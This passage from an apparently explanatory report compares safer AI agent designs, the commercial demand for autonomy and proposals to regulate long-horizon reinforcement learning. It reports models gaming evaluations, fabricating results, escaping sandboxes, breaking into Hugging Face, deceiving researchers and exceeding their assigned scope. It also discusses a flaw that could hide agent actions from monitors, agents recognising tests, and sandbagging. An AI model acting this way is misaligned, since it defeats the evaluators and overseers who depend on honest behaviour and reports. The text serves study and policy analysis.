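AssistanceZero did as well with the search switched off after training, so its advantage didn't come from extra computation during the game. It also helped real players, who needed significantly fewer building actions than when they worked alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained to imitate an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. Players were impressed that when they removed one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant removed similar ones.

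The comparison with imitation was somewhat uneven. The imitation-trained assistant learned from recordings of an expert helping in only nine games, while AssistanceZero could practice in simulated games in which a program had access to the plan and scored every block. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings, because they thought it would be hard to judge a single move on its own.

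This practice required a realistic simulated person. Simulations that assumed people pursue their goals almost perfectly completed at least 96% of a house in five minutes, while real players completed 42%. The imitator with planning, built from just 18 recorded games by five people, completed 44%. This suggests that a usable model of human error can require little data when the task is narrow.

The experiment gives some idea of how much performance an agent loses when it doesn't know its goal. One of those near-perfect simulated builders was trained with PPO, and it could build nearly a whole house alone because it could see the plan. Without the plan, an assistant trained with PPO barely helped, and AssistanceZero built about a quarter of the house. Hiding the goal from the agent therefore sacrifices a lot of performance if the developer could have written the goal down exactly. When the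 developer can't do that, an agent that knows the goal isn't an option, so the relevant measure is AssistanceZero's advantage over the other assistants.

The experiment doesn't test Cohen's objection, because the assistant had no opportunity to tamper with its evidence. The assistant could also represent only goals that were arrangements of blocks, so it could not have concluded that the goal was a recording of someone building. This restriction is the strongest possible prior belief about what people want, but it limits the assistant to building with blocks. A general-purpose assistant would have to consider a much wider range of goals, some of which might concern recordings.

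### Assistance games for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues have sketched how developers could train a language model in the same way, but left this for future work. One language model would receive a written task and play the user. The assistant would have to discover the task through conversation, and another model would judge at the end whether it had succeeded. The assistant would then have an incentive to ask questions, unlike chatbots trained on ratings of single responses. Fooling the simulated user wouldn't help, because the judge would score the assistant on the real task. For programming, hidden test cases could replace the judge and reward the assistant for fixing bugs that the user hadn't noticed.

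Under this proposal, the judge's verdict is still a reward, and training would reinforce whatever the assistant did earlier in the conversation to obtain it. Højmark and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 became more responsive to its grader's supposed preferences as RL continued. A language model trained in an assistance game might likewise learn to satisfy the judge rather than the user, even though the game defines success as achieving the user's goal. The Minecraft assistant was less exposed to this problem because its training score compared the blocks directly with the plan, but few tasks that people give language models have such an exact plan.

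## Commercial demand for autonomous agents

The safer designs all give up some performance, so a developer who adopts one may lose customers to a competitor who doesn't. How much performance the developer can give up without losing too many customers depends on how much customers gain from agents that work alone, and on how much harm those agents do when they cheat or exceed their instructions.

### Why tools might lose to agents

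In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern distinguished AI tools, which work out the best action and show it to a person, from agents, which also take the action. Google Maps is a tool in this sense, since it shows a driver the fastest route. Some researchers had proposed building only tools, so that AI systems could do nothing without human approval. Gwern argued that customers would abandon tools for agents, partly because agents save human time and partly because learning to act makes a system more capable.

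The point about human time rests on Amdahl's law. As one step of a process gets faster, the other steps take up more of the total time, so further improvements to that step help less. If a person who approves stock trades causes half the delay in a trading program, no improvement to the program can make trading more than twice as fast. A company therefore gains more by removing the person as the AI system improves. People may also stop adding anything useful. In chess tournaments where humans played alongside programs, the humans chose most of the moves at first. From about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong square.

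Gwern expects customers to prefer agents to tools unless the agents are considerably worse, but allows that regulation or fear of rare disasters could slow or stop their adoption. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise attributes developers' interest in agents to demand from users.

Learning to act could make a system more capable because the system can then choose its own experience. For example, recordings of random arm movements may contain no successful grips for a program to learn from, but a program that tries its best guess, observes the result and tries again will produce successful grips sooner. AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting human moves, and became superhuman by playing against itself.

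Gwern also gives a short proof. An agent can always refrain from acting and only give advice, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and that its horizon is long enough for exploration to be worthwhile. It therefore has little bearing on agents whose designers have shortened the horizon for safety.

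Many of Gwern's other examples don't need a long horizon. He counts a network as acting when it selects which part of a sentence to process most, or which picture to learn from next. Such choices improve predictions almost immediately. These examples support letting systems make choices, but not rewarding the early steps of a long task for its final result. Gwern also concedes that training agents can take much more computation.

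Another objection is that predicting a fixed collection of data is the most efficient way to turn computing power into knowledge, so most of an agent's intelligence would still come from prediction. In an experiment by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, replacing a few of a base model's tokens recovered most of what RL had added, which fits this view. But if the small improvement from RL decides whether an agent finishes a long job, customers will pay for it.

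### Which designs need people on hand

The argument about human time is an objection only to designs that need human involvement while the agent works. An imitator that answers customers' emails without supervision is an agent in the commercial sense, even though nobody trained it on the results of its emails.

| Design | Human time needed while the agent works |
|---|---|
| Imitation learner | None |
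| Quantilizer, or agent with a KL penalty | None |
| Agent trained with MONA | None, because overseers judge its steps during training |
| Agent with a Scientist AI guardrail | None, but a second large model runs at every step |
| Pessimistic agent, or imitator that asks for help | A mentor's, less and less often |
| Agent in an assistance game | Some, to give the agent evidence about its goal |
| Many short services | Enough to choose the tasks and the strategy |
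| Agent in a sealed room | An operator's, throughout |

The designs in the first three rows would lose customers only if they did worse work or cost more to train, but an agent in a sealed room would lose most of the market for autonomous agents no matter how well it performed.

### Safe training has to be economical

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) made it a requirement of their research that training an aligned agent, one that does what its user intends, should have no drawbacks in cost or performance compared with other ways of training agents. Any drawback would give developers a commercial reason to build unaligned ones.

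They proposed training one model to predict users' judgments, then using RL to train an agent to score well with that model. They thought this could be economical because users would judge only outcomes, and only some of those. They expected less from methods in which people demonstrate a task or rate the value of each action. These require people to know roughly the best way to do the task, so they typically don't lead to strongly superhuman performance. This criticism applies to imitation and, less severely, to MONA.

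None of the safer designs meets the requirement on every task, but developers may still choose one. Suppose a restricted agent costs the same as an unrestricted one and does 10% less useful work. A developer would still do better with the restricted agent if the unrestricted agent's misbehavior cost the developer more than 10% of that agent's value through refunds, security work and delayed releases. The developer would not count harm to anyone else.

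### Agents that finish longer tasks

METR measures progress in agents by their 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that task length is measured by how long the task takes a person, not how long the model can keep running. The time horizon also differs from an agent's horizon in RL, since a model could have a time horizon of many hours even if its training rewarded each step separately.

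METR's time-horizon test has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. In late 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as failure. That is about four times as long, though the uncertainty ranges overlap slightly. Transformer describes the newer figure as roughly level with that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below that of Claude Mythos.

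Agents save people more time on longer tasks. Suppose a person spends half an hour assigning and checking each task, and redoes the whole task whenever the agent fails. If the agent succeeds half the time, it saves nothing on a one-hour task, because the person spends half an hour assigning and checking it and an average of half an hour redoing failed work. On an 11-hour task, the person spends an average of 6 hours instead of 11, a saving of 45%.

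OpenAI confirms that it trains its leading models with RL, but the companies publish little about how they assign rewards over long tasks. So outsiders can't tell how much of the increase in time horizons comes from rewarding early steps for late results and how much from larger models or better data. The increase shows that customers can buy more autonomy than they could a year ago, but it doesn't show that long-horizon RL was necessary to provide it.

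### What customers pay

AI companies' revenue gives some idea of the demand. Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, then to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as in the first half of 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* adds that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, each generated at least $100,000 in revenue for Anthropic in the year to September. These are Anthropic's own figures, from the prospectus it published before selling shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns that the information is incomplete and may change.

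Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same six months. About $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge that arose because the company had become more valuable. The operating loss was only $693 million, or 4% of revenue. Computing cost $8.9 billion, more than half of revenue.

*We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic also has $518 billion of computing commitments that it largely cannot cancel. That is about 16 years of revenue at the pace of early 2026. The company needs its sales to keep growing quickly, which makes it harder to adopt a design that would reduce them. In its prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that using AI in its own research may make capabilities advance faster than its safety work.

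The figures do not separate agents from chatbots. They also can't show whether customers would reject a safer agent that did slightly worse work, because no large developer appears to have offered them that choice. Developers do seem to believe that small differences in performance matter. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it announced that in its own comparison the model had beaten Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a benchmark of multistep professional work at a fraction of the cost, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

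### More agents, but no more companies with profits from AI

Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 for *The state of AI in 2026*, a report by the consulting firm McKinsey. They defined agents as AI systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. Among respondents at organizations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their organization was scaling agents, meaning it had moved past trials to wider use, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organizations stayed at 22%.

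Only 37% of respondents said that AI had contributed anything to their organization's earnings before interest and tax (EBIT). Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025) reported 39% in McKinsey's previous survey, and the difference could be chance. The question covered every use of AI and only whether it had any effect, so the figure would miss any increase in profit at companies that already benefited. But the share of respondents who attributed at least 5% of EBIT to AI and called its value significant also stayed at about 6%. These figures are all based on respondents' impressions, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI.

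Companies are evidently expanding their use of agents before most of them can see a profit from AI. In the same survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, and 60% expected their organization to invest more in it over the next year. A company that can't detect an effect of AI on its profits is unlikely to notice from its accounts that an agent does a few percent less work. It may still choose the agent with the best benchmark score, since scores are easier to see.

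Price also limits demand. One respondent in five said that operating costs, including token charges, had restricted their organization's use of AI. Michael Chui, one of the McKinsey researchers, notes that the number of tokens companies use has grown faster than the price per token has fallen. A guardrail as capable as the agent it monitors would add to these costs at every step. With MONA, the developer would instead pay for approval judgments during training and could spread that cost over all its customers.

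The 92 respondents with the largest gains from AI were more than three times as likely as the others to report scaling agents in most business functions. But their organizations were also more likely to have rules about when a person must check a model's output. This could mean that agents bring larger gains when people supervise them, or only that well-run companies tend to do both. The companies that gain most from AI have not simply removed people from the process, although Gwern's argument would suggest that they would.

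### What cheating costs users

METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depend heavily on how METR counts cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
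| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data on several of the most informative long tasks, and counting them as successes gave a figure far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tests.

The first row is the most relevant to someone who needs working software, because a program that passes only by exploiting the test is useless. The last row makes the model look at least 24 times as capable. A comparison that counted cheating as success would therefore greatly overstate how much capability a developer gives up by choosing an agent that doesn't cheat.

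Cheating also reduces the time that an agent saves. In the example of the 11-hour task, if the person has to spend four hours checking for cheating each time, instead of half an hour, the average human time rises from 6 hours to 9.5, and the saving falls from 45% to 14%. If a task has no reliable check, the person might not discover the cheating until the software fails in use. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results, according to R&D World.

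METR did not trace the cheating to long-horizon RL, and notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can change how often a model cheats. Experiments on o3 by Højmark and colleagues make RL a plausible cause. If RL is the cause, MONA would probably discourage only the cheating that took several steps.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved openly and that OpenAI caught it. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block any that depended on confidential information.

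### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents without their usual guardrails in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* describes how the agents exploited a software vulnerability to reach the internet. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

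The scorer in an evaluation has the same role as the process that provides reward in training, so the incident resembles an early step in Cohen's argument, in which an agent tries to learn what determines its reward. But OpenAI was evaluating these agents, not training them, and learning how a scorer works is far less than taking lasting control of it. The incident is better evidence that agents will break rules to learn about their scores than that they will give up a task to secure a reward.

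On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the incident and preliminary evidence that its coming model, Astra, might have critical cyberattack abilities. The journalist Alex Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety. OpenAI said that, for two weeks, it had stopped RL training aimed at deployment. At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it had paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks and halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities.

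In September, an OpenAI agent in training got out of an environment that was supposed to have no internet access and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, for 11 days, and resumed reinforcement learning on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents attack its own research systems, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some connection to the outside.

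OpenAI has also told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this.

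In late September, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that people expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help. In internal tests, however, the model disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI told reporters, more mildly, that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization." The fault undermined the model's main selling point, because a customer can't leave an agent unsupervised if it may exceed its authority.

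### Delay, or a different design?

OpenAI has responded mainly with containment, monitoring and delay. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, nearly two months after canceling GPT-6.1. The next day, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described how the company reviews safety at each stage of development and requires stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. OpenAI acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

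The company also trains its most advanced models without live internet access. This resembles Cohen's sealed room, but the people who use the results are outside it, and the arrangement doesn't limit the agent's horizon. Cutting the connection makes it harder for an agent to reach the outside world, but doesn't change what the agent could gain there. Training offline may also reduce capability, because an agent can't practice on live websites it will later have to use.

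When models improve quickly, a delay can cost a developer as much as a less capable design. METR's estimates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol imply that OpenAI's time horizon doubled about every three and a half months. If that pace continued, a developer who was always d months late would offer a time horizon of

2^(−d/3.5)

times what it could have offered without the delay. For two months, this comes to 0.67, so the delay costs as much as a design that shortens the time horizon by a third. The calculation is rough, since METR doesn't consider its later estimate robust and OpenAI presumably improved the model in other ways during those two months. But it suggests that a leading developer can survive a substantial loss of capability, at least when its main competitor is also pausing some of its training.

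The comparison works for a design that always stays the same distance behind, perhaps because it needs more data or human time, but not for one with a ceiling on its capability. If imitators can't rise far above the best human judgment while RL agents keep improving, the gap grows every year.

A developer would switch designs if misbehavior cost it more than the restriction would. OpenAI's known losses include 25 days of paused training, a canceled release and a rebuilt research system. Yet in November 2026 it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg, so the losses had not driven investors away. Hugging Face and the other affected organizations bore some of the costs, and a developer can ignore those costs unless customers, courts or governments make it pay. So far, the losses have delayed releases but have not given OpenAI enough reason to abandon RL.

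They do strengthen the case for some safer designs over others. Customers want agents that work alone, and cheating and unauthorized actions make such agents less useful. Pure imitation reduces performance on long tasks and a sealed room removes autonomy, while MONA keeps the autonomy and removes some of the incentive to cheat. Farquhar and colleagues advised holding MONA in reserve, but the case for waiting is weaker now that cheating has made a standard test of capability unreliable. Without tests of MONA on the hours-long jobs companies want to delegate, however, a developer still can't compare the performance it would lose by using MONA with the losses from another canceled release.

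## Proposals to restrict long-horizon reinforcement learning

Governments could restrict long-horizon RL by law instead of leaving the choice to developers. In April 2024, *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, Science) proposed a ban on building the most capable agents that plan far ahead. Its co-authors include Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

### A ban above a capability threshold

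The ban would apply to long-term planning agents (LTPAs). An LTPA is an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer plan A to plan B when it expects A to do more for a given goal over a long time horizon. The main example in current research is an agent trained with long-horizon RL, which reinforces early actions for rewards that arrive many steps later. A program that plans a factory's deliveries for the next year also fits the definition, but the ban wouldn't cover it because it is far too weak to escape human control. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy's podcast in 2024 that some LTPAs could in theory be magnificent. He is concerned that nobody knows how to make one that wouldn't escape human control if it could.

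Regulators often test dangerous products before approving them, but Cohen and colleagues argue that this would fail for a sufficiently capable long-term planning agent (LTPA). If testers gave the agent a real chance to escape, it might succeed. If they simulated the chance, an agent that recognized the simulation would behave well, because only agents that pass get real opportunities later. Cohen points out that such tests could work for years and support hundreds of papers, then stop working with the first agent that recognized the simulation.

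Present tests are still useful despite this argument. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating, and OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market because of results from its own tests. But a clean result becomes weaker evidence as agents get better at recognizing tests. Methods that read a model's internal activity might avoid this problem if they became reliable enough.

Cohen proposes that regulators set the threshold by listing the abilities an agent would need to take over infrastructure, then estimating what resources and training could produce them. He suggests training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, as a crude measure. He is unsure where the limit should be, perhaps at 10 to the power of 20-something or 30-something operations.

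Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, gives a common rule for estimating compute: six operations per parameter for each token of training text. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, comes to

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵.

A pure imitator of the same size, trained on the same text, would need the same amount of compute. Compute can therefore indicate how capable a system might be, but regulators would have to establish separately whether it was a long-term planning agent (LTPA).

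Cohen and colleagues also propose strict controls on the resources needed to build dangerous LTPAs, and mandatory reporting to help prevent illegal projects. For other countries, Cohen suggests treaties with compliance checks, or restrictions on access to the necessary hardware.

Systems below the threshold would stay legal, and Cohen would also exempt systems that only imitate people, however capable they are. He accepts that the ban would stop some harmless agents. He would impose it without waiting for researchers to learn to tell safe LTPAs from dangerous ones, and would relax it as they did.

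### Limiting how long an agent works alone

Osogami, a researcher at IBM, shares the concern about long-term planning agents (LTPAs) but doubts that training compute can be used to identify them. Much of an agent's planning ability now comes from computation after training, such as a search through possible sequences of actions. An agent can also store the results of a search, or learn from them, so that it later needs little computation to reach the same result. Osogami would limit the number of actions an agent may take before a person has to intervene.

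A developer would give the regulator a list of the actions its agent can take alone, the maximum number it can take in a row, and evidence that shorter sequences were safe. The count could include only actions that affect the outside world, such as commands to other programs, and not internal reasoning. Once experience showed that sequences of T − 1 actions carried very low risk, the regulator would allow sequences of T actions.

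This evidence could take a long time to collect. If n independent runs end without a disaster, the developer can be 95% confident that the risk per run is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million clean runs. If the regulator raised the limit by one action a week, agents would need 19 years to reach 1,000 actions. Raising it tenfold each time would take only three steps, but safety at 100 actions is much weaker evidence of safety at 1,000 than safety at 999 is. Osogami writes that the intention is to slow the growth of autonomy.

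Cohen's objection to testing applies here too, since an agent that hides its intentions until it can succeed will behave well in every shorter run. Osogami himself warns of agents that act harmlessly until a set date, and presents the cap as a starting point rather than a full solution. An agent limited to fifty actions could also use one to launch a program that runs for a year. Osogami would count the joint actions of agents that work together, but has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance.

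Applied to the safer designs, the two proposals imply roughly the following.

| System | Ban on capable LTPAs | Cap on autonomous actions |
|---|---|---|
| Pure imitation learner | Allowed | Has to stop at the cap |
| Short-horizon agent in a sealed room | Allowed | Hardly affected, because an operator answers each message |
| Agent trained with MONA | Probably allowed, because later results don't affect its reward | Has to stop at the cap |
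| Pessimistic agent, or assistant pursuing a person's long-term goal | Forbidden until regulators are confident it is safe | Has to stop at the cap |
| Agent trained with long-horizon RL | Forbidden | Allowed, but has to stop at the cap |

The ban would therefore cover Cohen's own pessimistic agent, which plans far ahead, until regulators accepted the case for its safety. The cap would restrict every system that customers want to run unattended for hours, including those with no incentive to tamper with their reward. Because the cap would still permit long-horizon RL, an agent with that incentive could use its limited actions to work toward control of its reward.

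*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes a third kind of limit, a legal ceiling on an agent's measured "agency," comparable to an emission standard. Regulators would need a reliable way to measure agency, but a capable agent could deliberately score low on behavioral tests.

### Two firms and a ban

Any such rule has to survive competition between developers. Suppose two firms sell AI agents, and each chooses between a safe design and long-horizon RL. The table shows a firm's earnings after accident costs, in invented units.

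| Firm's choice | Rival uses a safe design | Rival uses long-horizon RL |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | 10 | 4 |
| Long-horizon RL | 11 | 7 |

Without a ban, each firm earns more by using long-horizon RL, whatever its rival does. It earns 11 instead of 10 if the rival stays safe, and 7 instead of 4 if the rival also uses long-horizon RL. Both firms therefore choose it and earn 7, although each would earn 10 if both stayed safe.

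A ban changes a firm's choice through its expected penalty, the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. For complying to be the better choice, the penalty must exceed 1 if the firm's rival complies and 3 if the rival cheats. With a penalty of 2, a firm earns 10 by complying and 9 by cheating if its rival complies, but 4 by complying and 5 by cheating if its rival cheats. Both firms may then comply or both may cheat, depending on what each expects the other to do, so inspections can help both by catching violators and by reassuring firms that their rivals are complying.

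If inspectors catch only one violation in ten, the fine must exceed 10 to deter a firm whose rival complies and 30 to deter a firm whose rival violates. When both firms violate, each earns only 7, so neither could pay a fine of 30 out of its earnings. A regulator that catches so few violations would need a harsher sanction, such as closing the firm.

The required penalty also depends on how much capability the safe design gives up. Let g be the extra income a lone long-horizon firm gets because its agents are better. Suppose accidents cost that firm 3, and its safe rival earns 1.5g less because of lost customers and lower prices. When both firms use long-horizon RL, neither has an advantage, so each earns 10 − 3 = 7. To deter a firm from using long-horizon RL, the penalty must exceed g − 3 if its rival is safe and 1.5g − 3 if its rival violates the restriction. In the original example, g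 = 4.

| Capability gap g | Lone long-horizon firm earns | Its safe rival earns | Penalty needed beside a safe rival | Penalty needed beside a violator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8.5 | None | None |
| 2.5 | 9.5 | 6.25 | None | 0.75 |
| 4 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 13 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

At g = 1, accidents cost more than the better agents bring in, so firms stay safe without a ban. At g = 2.5, no firm gains by being the first to violate the ban, so it costs little and needs almost no enforcement. At g = 6, a safe firm without legal protection earns almost nothing when competing with a violator. Firms need the ban most at this level, but they also gain most by breaking it. The table leaves out customers, who lose more from a ban as the gap grows, and everyone else an accident might harm. Making firms pay for harm to others would raise the accident cost above 3 and lower both required penalties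 by the same amount.

Nobody knows which row is closest to the real market, because nobody has compared the safer designs with long-horizon RL on the jobs that companies want to delegate. A law could protect people with little loss of capability if the performance gap is small, but it would need strong enforcement from the start if the gap is large.

The two firms could agree to stay safe without waiting for a law, but competitors who agree to hold back their products may face antitrust claims. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) addresses this risk.

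A national ban is also weak because a government can't easily fine a firm abroad. In *The loss of control of AI*, a talk at the University of Maryland, Cohen (2026) said that pessimism, imitation and myopia appear to unavoidably reduce capability, so countries will need to coordinate to avoid a race to the bottom.

How much capability a country could give up on its own without falling behind depends on the size of its lead. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks leading US developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If time horizons double every three and a half months, as METR's estimates for two OpenAI models imply, a restriction that cut the time horizon of US agents by 70% would use up a six-month lead, and a cut of about 90% would use up a year's lead. By this rough measure,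 the United States could stay ahead after a substantial one-time loss, but it would eventually lose its lead if the restricted agents fell further behind every year.

### Can an inspector check a horizon?

A customer or regulator can't determine an agent's training horizon from its behavior. An agent trained by imitation may finish an eleven-hour job, and an agent trained for distant rewards may behave the same way. An inspector would need the training code and records, which show the discount rate, episode length and which rewards count toward which actions.

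Even an inspector who reads the code could be misled about an agent's time horizon. Krueger and colleagues found that repeatedly copying the most successful agents can favor long-term results whatever the discount rate, so the inspector would also have to look at how the developer chooses between versions of a model.

A simple legal test might require the reward for an action to be final within an hour. The developer would log the time of each action and each reward, and the inspector would check a sample. If 1% of the records broke the rule, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one violation.

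A developer could satisfy this test and still train for distant results. It could train a second network on records of the agent's finished projects to forecast, after every step, how much reward the project will eventually earn. It could then reward the agent immediately for raising the forecast. Every reward would arrive within the hour, but the agent would learn to act for the final result. Standard RL algorithms often use such a forecaster. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover the data behind every model that gives rewards, and distinguish a forecaster trained on the agent's results from the kind of overseer MONA requires, who judges each step in advance.

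Checks this detailed require people inside the company. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for embedded evaluators, outside experts with nearly the same access as employees. They would help assess training processes as well as finished models (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. They could probably verify a horizon limit, though nobody has asked them to.

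A law could also apply to companies rather than models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed regulating any developer that spends more than a certain amount on AI research or compute, and examining its procedures and activities. This would suit a rule on training horizons, because regulators would need to see how a company trains its models. But a small company that retrained somebody else's model might stay below the spending threshold.

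### Turning an imitator into a planner

The exemption for pure imitators would preserve a large part of the AI industry's work, but it is also the easiest part of the ban to exploit. Cohen accepts that an imitator may need abilities beyond those of the people it predicts, and that later training might redirect these hidden abilities toward another goal, perhaps easily.

He may be right to worry, since Zhang, Lu and colleagues recovered most of the improvement from RL by changing a few of the tokens a base model generated. A threshold based on total compute might not detect the retraining. If a developer spent 10²⁶ operations training an imitator and another 1% on long-horizon RL, the total would rise only to 1.01 × 10²⁶. The law would have to treat the retrained model as a new system and take into account what the extra training rewarded.

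Software can add planning to a language model without any training. *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying AI agents, describes a language model as the controller of a system that keeps a memory, makes plans, uses tools and acts without approval for each step. Its five-level scale of autonomy runs from tools that need an instruction for every action to systems that operate without human oversight. The agent software OpenClaw can reach the fourth level, where an agent breaks down a complex goal and carries it out from start to finish.

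A system that gets its plans from a model trained to imitate people may or may not be a long-term planning agent (LTPA). If it generates one plan and follows it, the plan is the kind a person might write. If it generates a hundred plans and carries out the one with the best forecast, it meets the definition, but no plan is more than a hundred times as likely to be carried out as it would be if the system generated only one. With a million plans, the limit rises to a million times, which offers almost no protection. A rule about training would miss all three systems. Regulators could limit how many plans a program compares, but a developer could evade a simple limit by dividing the search among several programs or by saving results from earlier searches.

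Restrictions are harder to enforce on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A company could legally train a capable model by imitation and release it, and someone else could then add planning software or retrain it with a published reinforcement learning method such as DAPO. Once copies exist in many countries, a regulator can't recall them. Control over large computing facilities may then be the only remaining check, and it would do little against planning software that runs on modest hardware.

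Cohen would restrict the release of models that pose a substantial risk and have researchers study them under containment. For an exempt imitator, the assessment would need to consider what someone could do with it after its release. Some open models would therefore face a legal burden that closed ones avoid, even if both were equally safe when their developers finished them.

### What the law covers

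The laws and accords in force in early December 2026 require developers to document and manage risks. According to lawyers and policy researchers, none of them limits an agent's horizon or forbids a training method.

| Measure | Status | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Duties such as technical documentation for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
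| California's frontier AI law | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks and reports of critical incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports |
| Illinois law | Enacted, with annual independent audits from 2028 | Transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary | Safeguards run by the industry |

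AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, writes in the summary *United States* that Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reports and whistleblowers. Members of Congress from both parties have proposed bills on mandatory audits, evaluations before release and ways to shut down dangerous systems, but none has become law.

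A developer can comply with all of these measures and still train an agent for rewards that arrive weeks later, as long as it documents and manages the risks as required. The EU's threshold resembles the one in the 2024 proposal, but it triggers duties rather than a prohibition. The existing laws could still help enforce a future ban, because they require developers to keep records that an inspector would need.

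### Safety cases before training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. In the long term, OpenAI wants this documentation to become a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

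Like the ban on LTPAs, this requirement would take effect before training finished, but it would let developers continue if their evidence was good enough. If regulators accepted good behavior in tests as evidence, a developer could get approval for an agent that behaved well because it recognized the tests. If regulators agreed with Cohen and colleagues that no such test is valid for capable LTPAs, the requirement would in effect ban those agents until somebody found another kind of evidence.

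A developer could argue instead that its agent can't escape its sandbox. OpenAI says that it can't yet rely fully on alignment to prevent harm during training, so it depends heavily on sandboxes and other security. These measures can reasonably support an argument that the training run is safe, but they provide little evidence about an agent that will later work on customers' computers. A developer using MONA could add an argument about incentives, because MONA training gives no reward for the later steps of a takeover.

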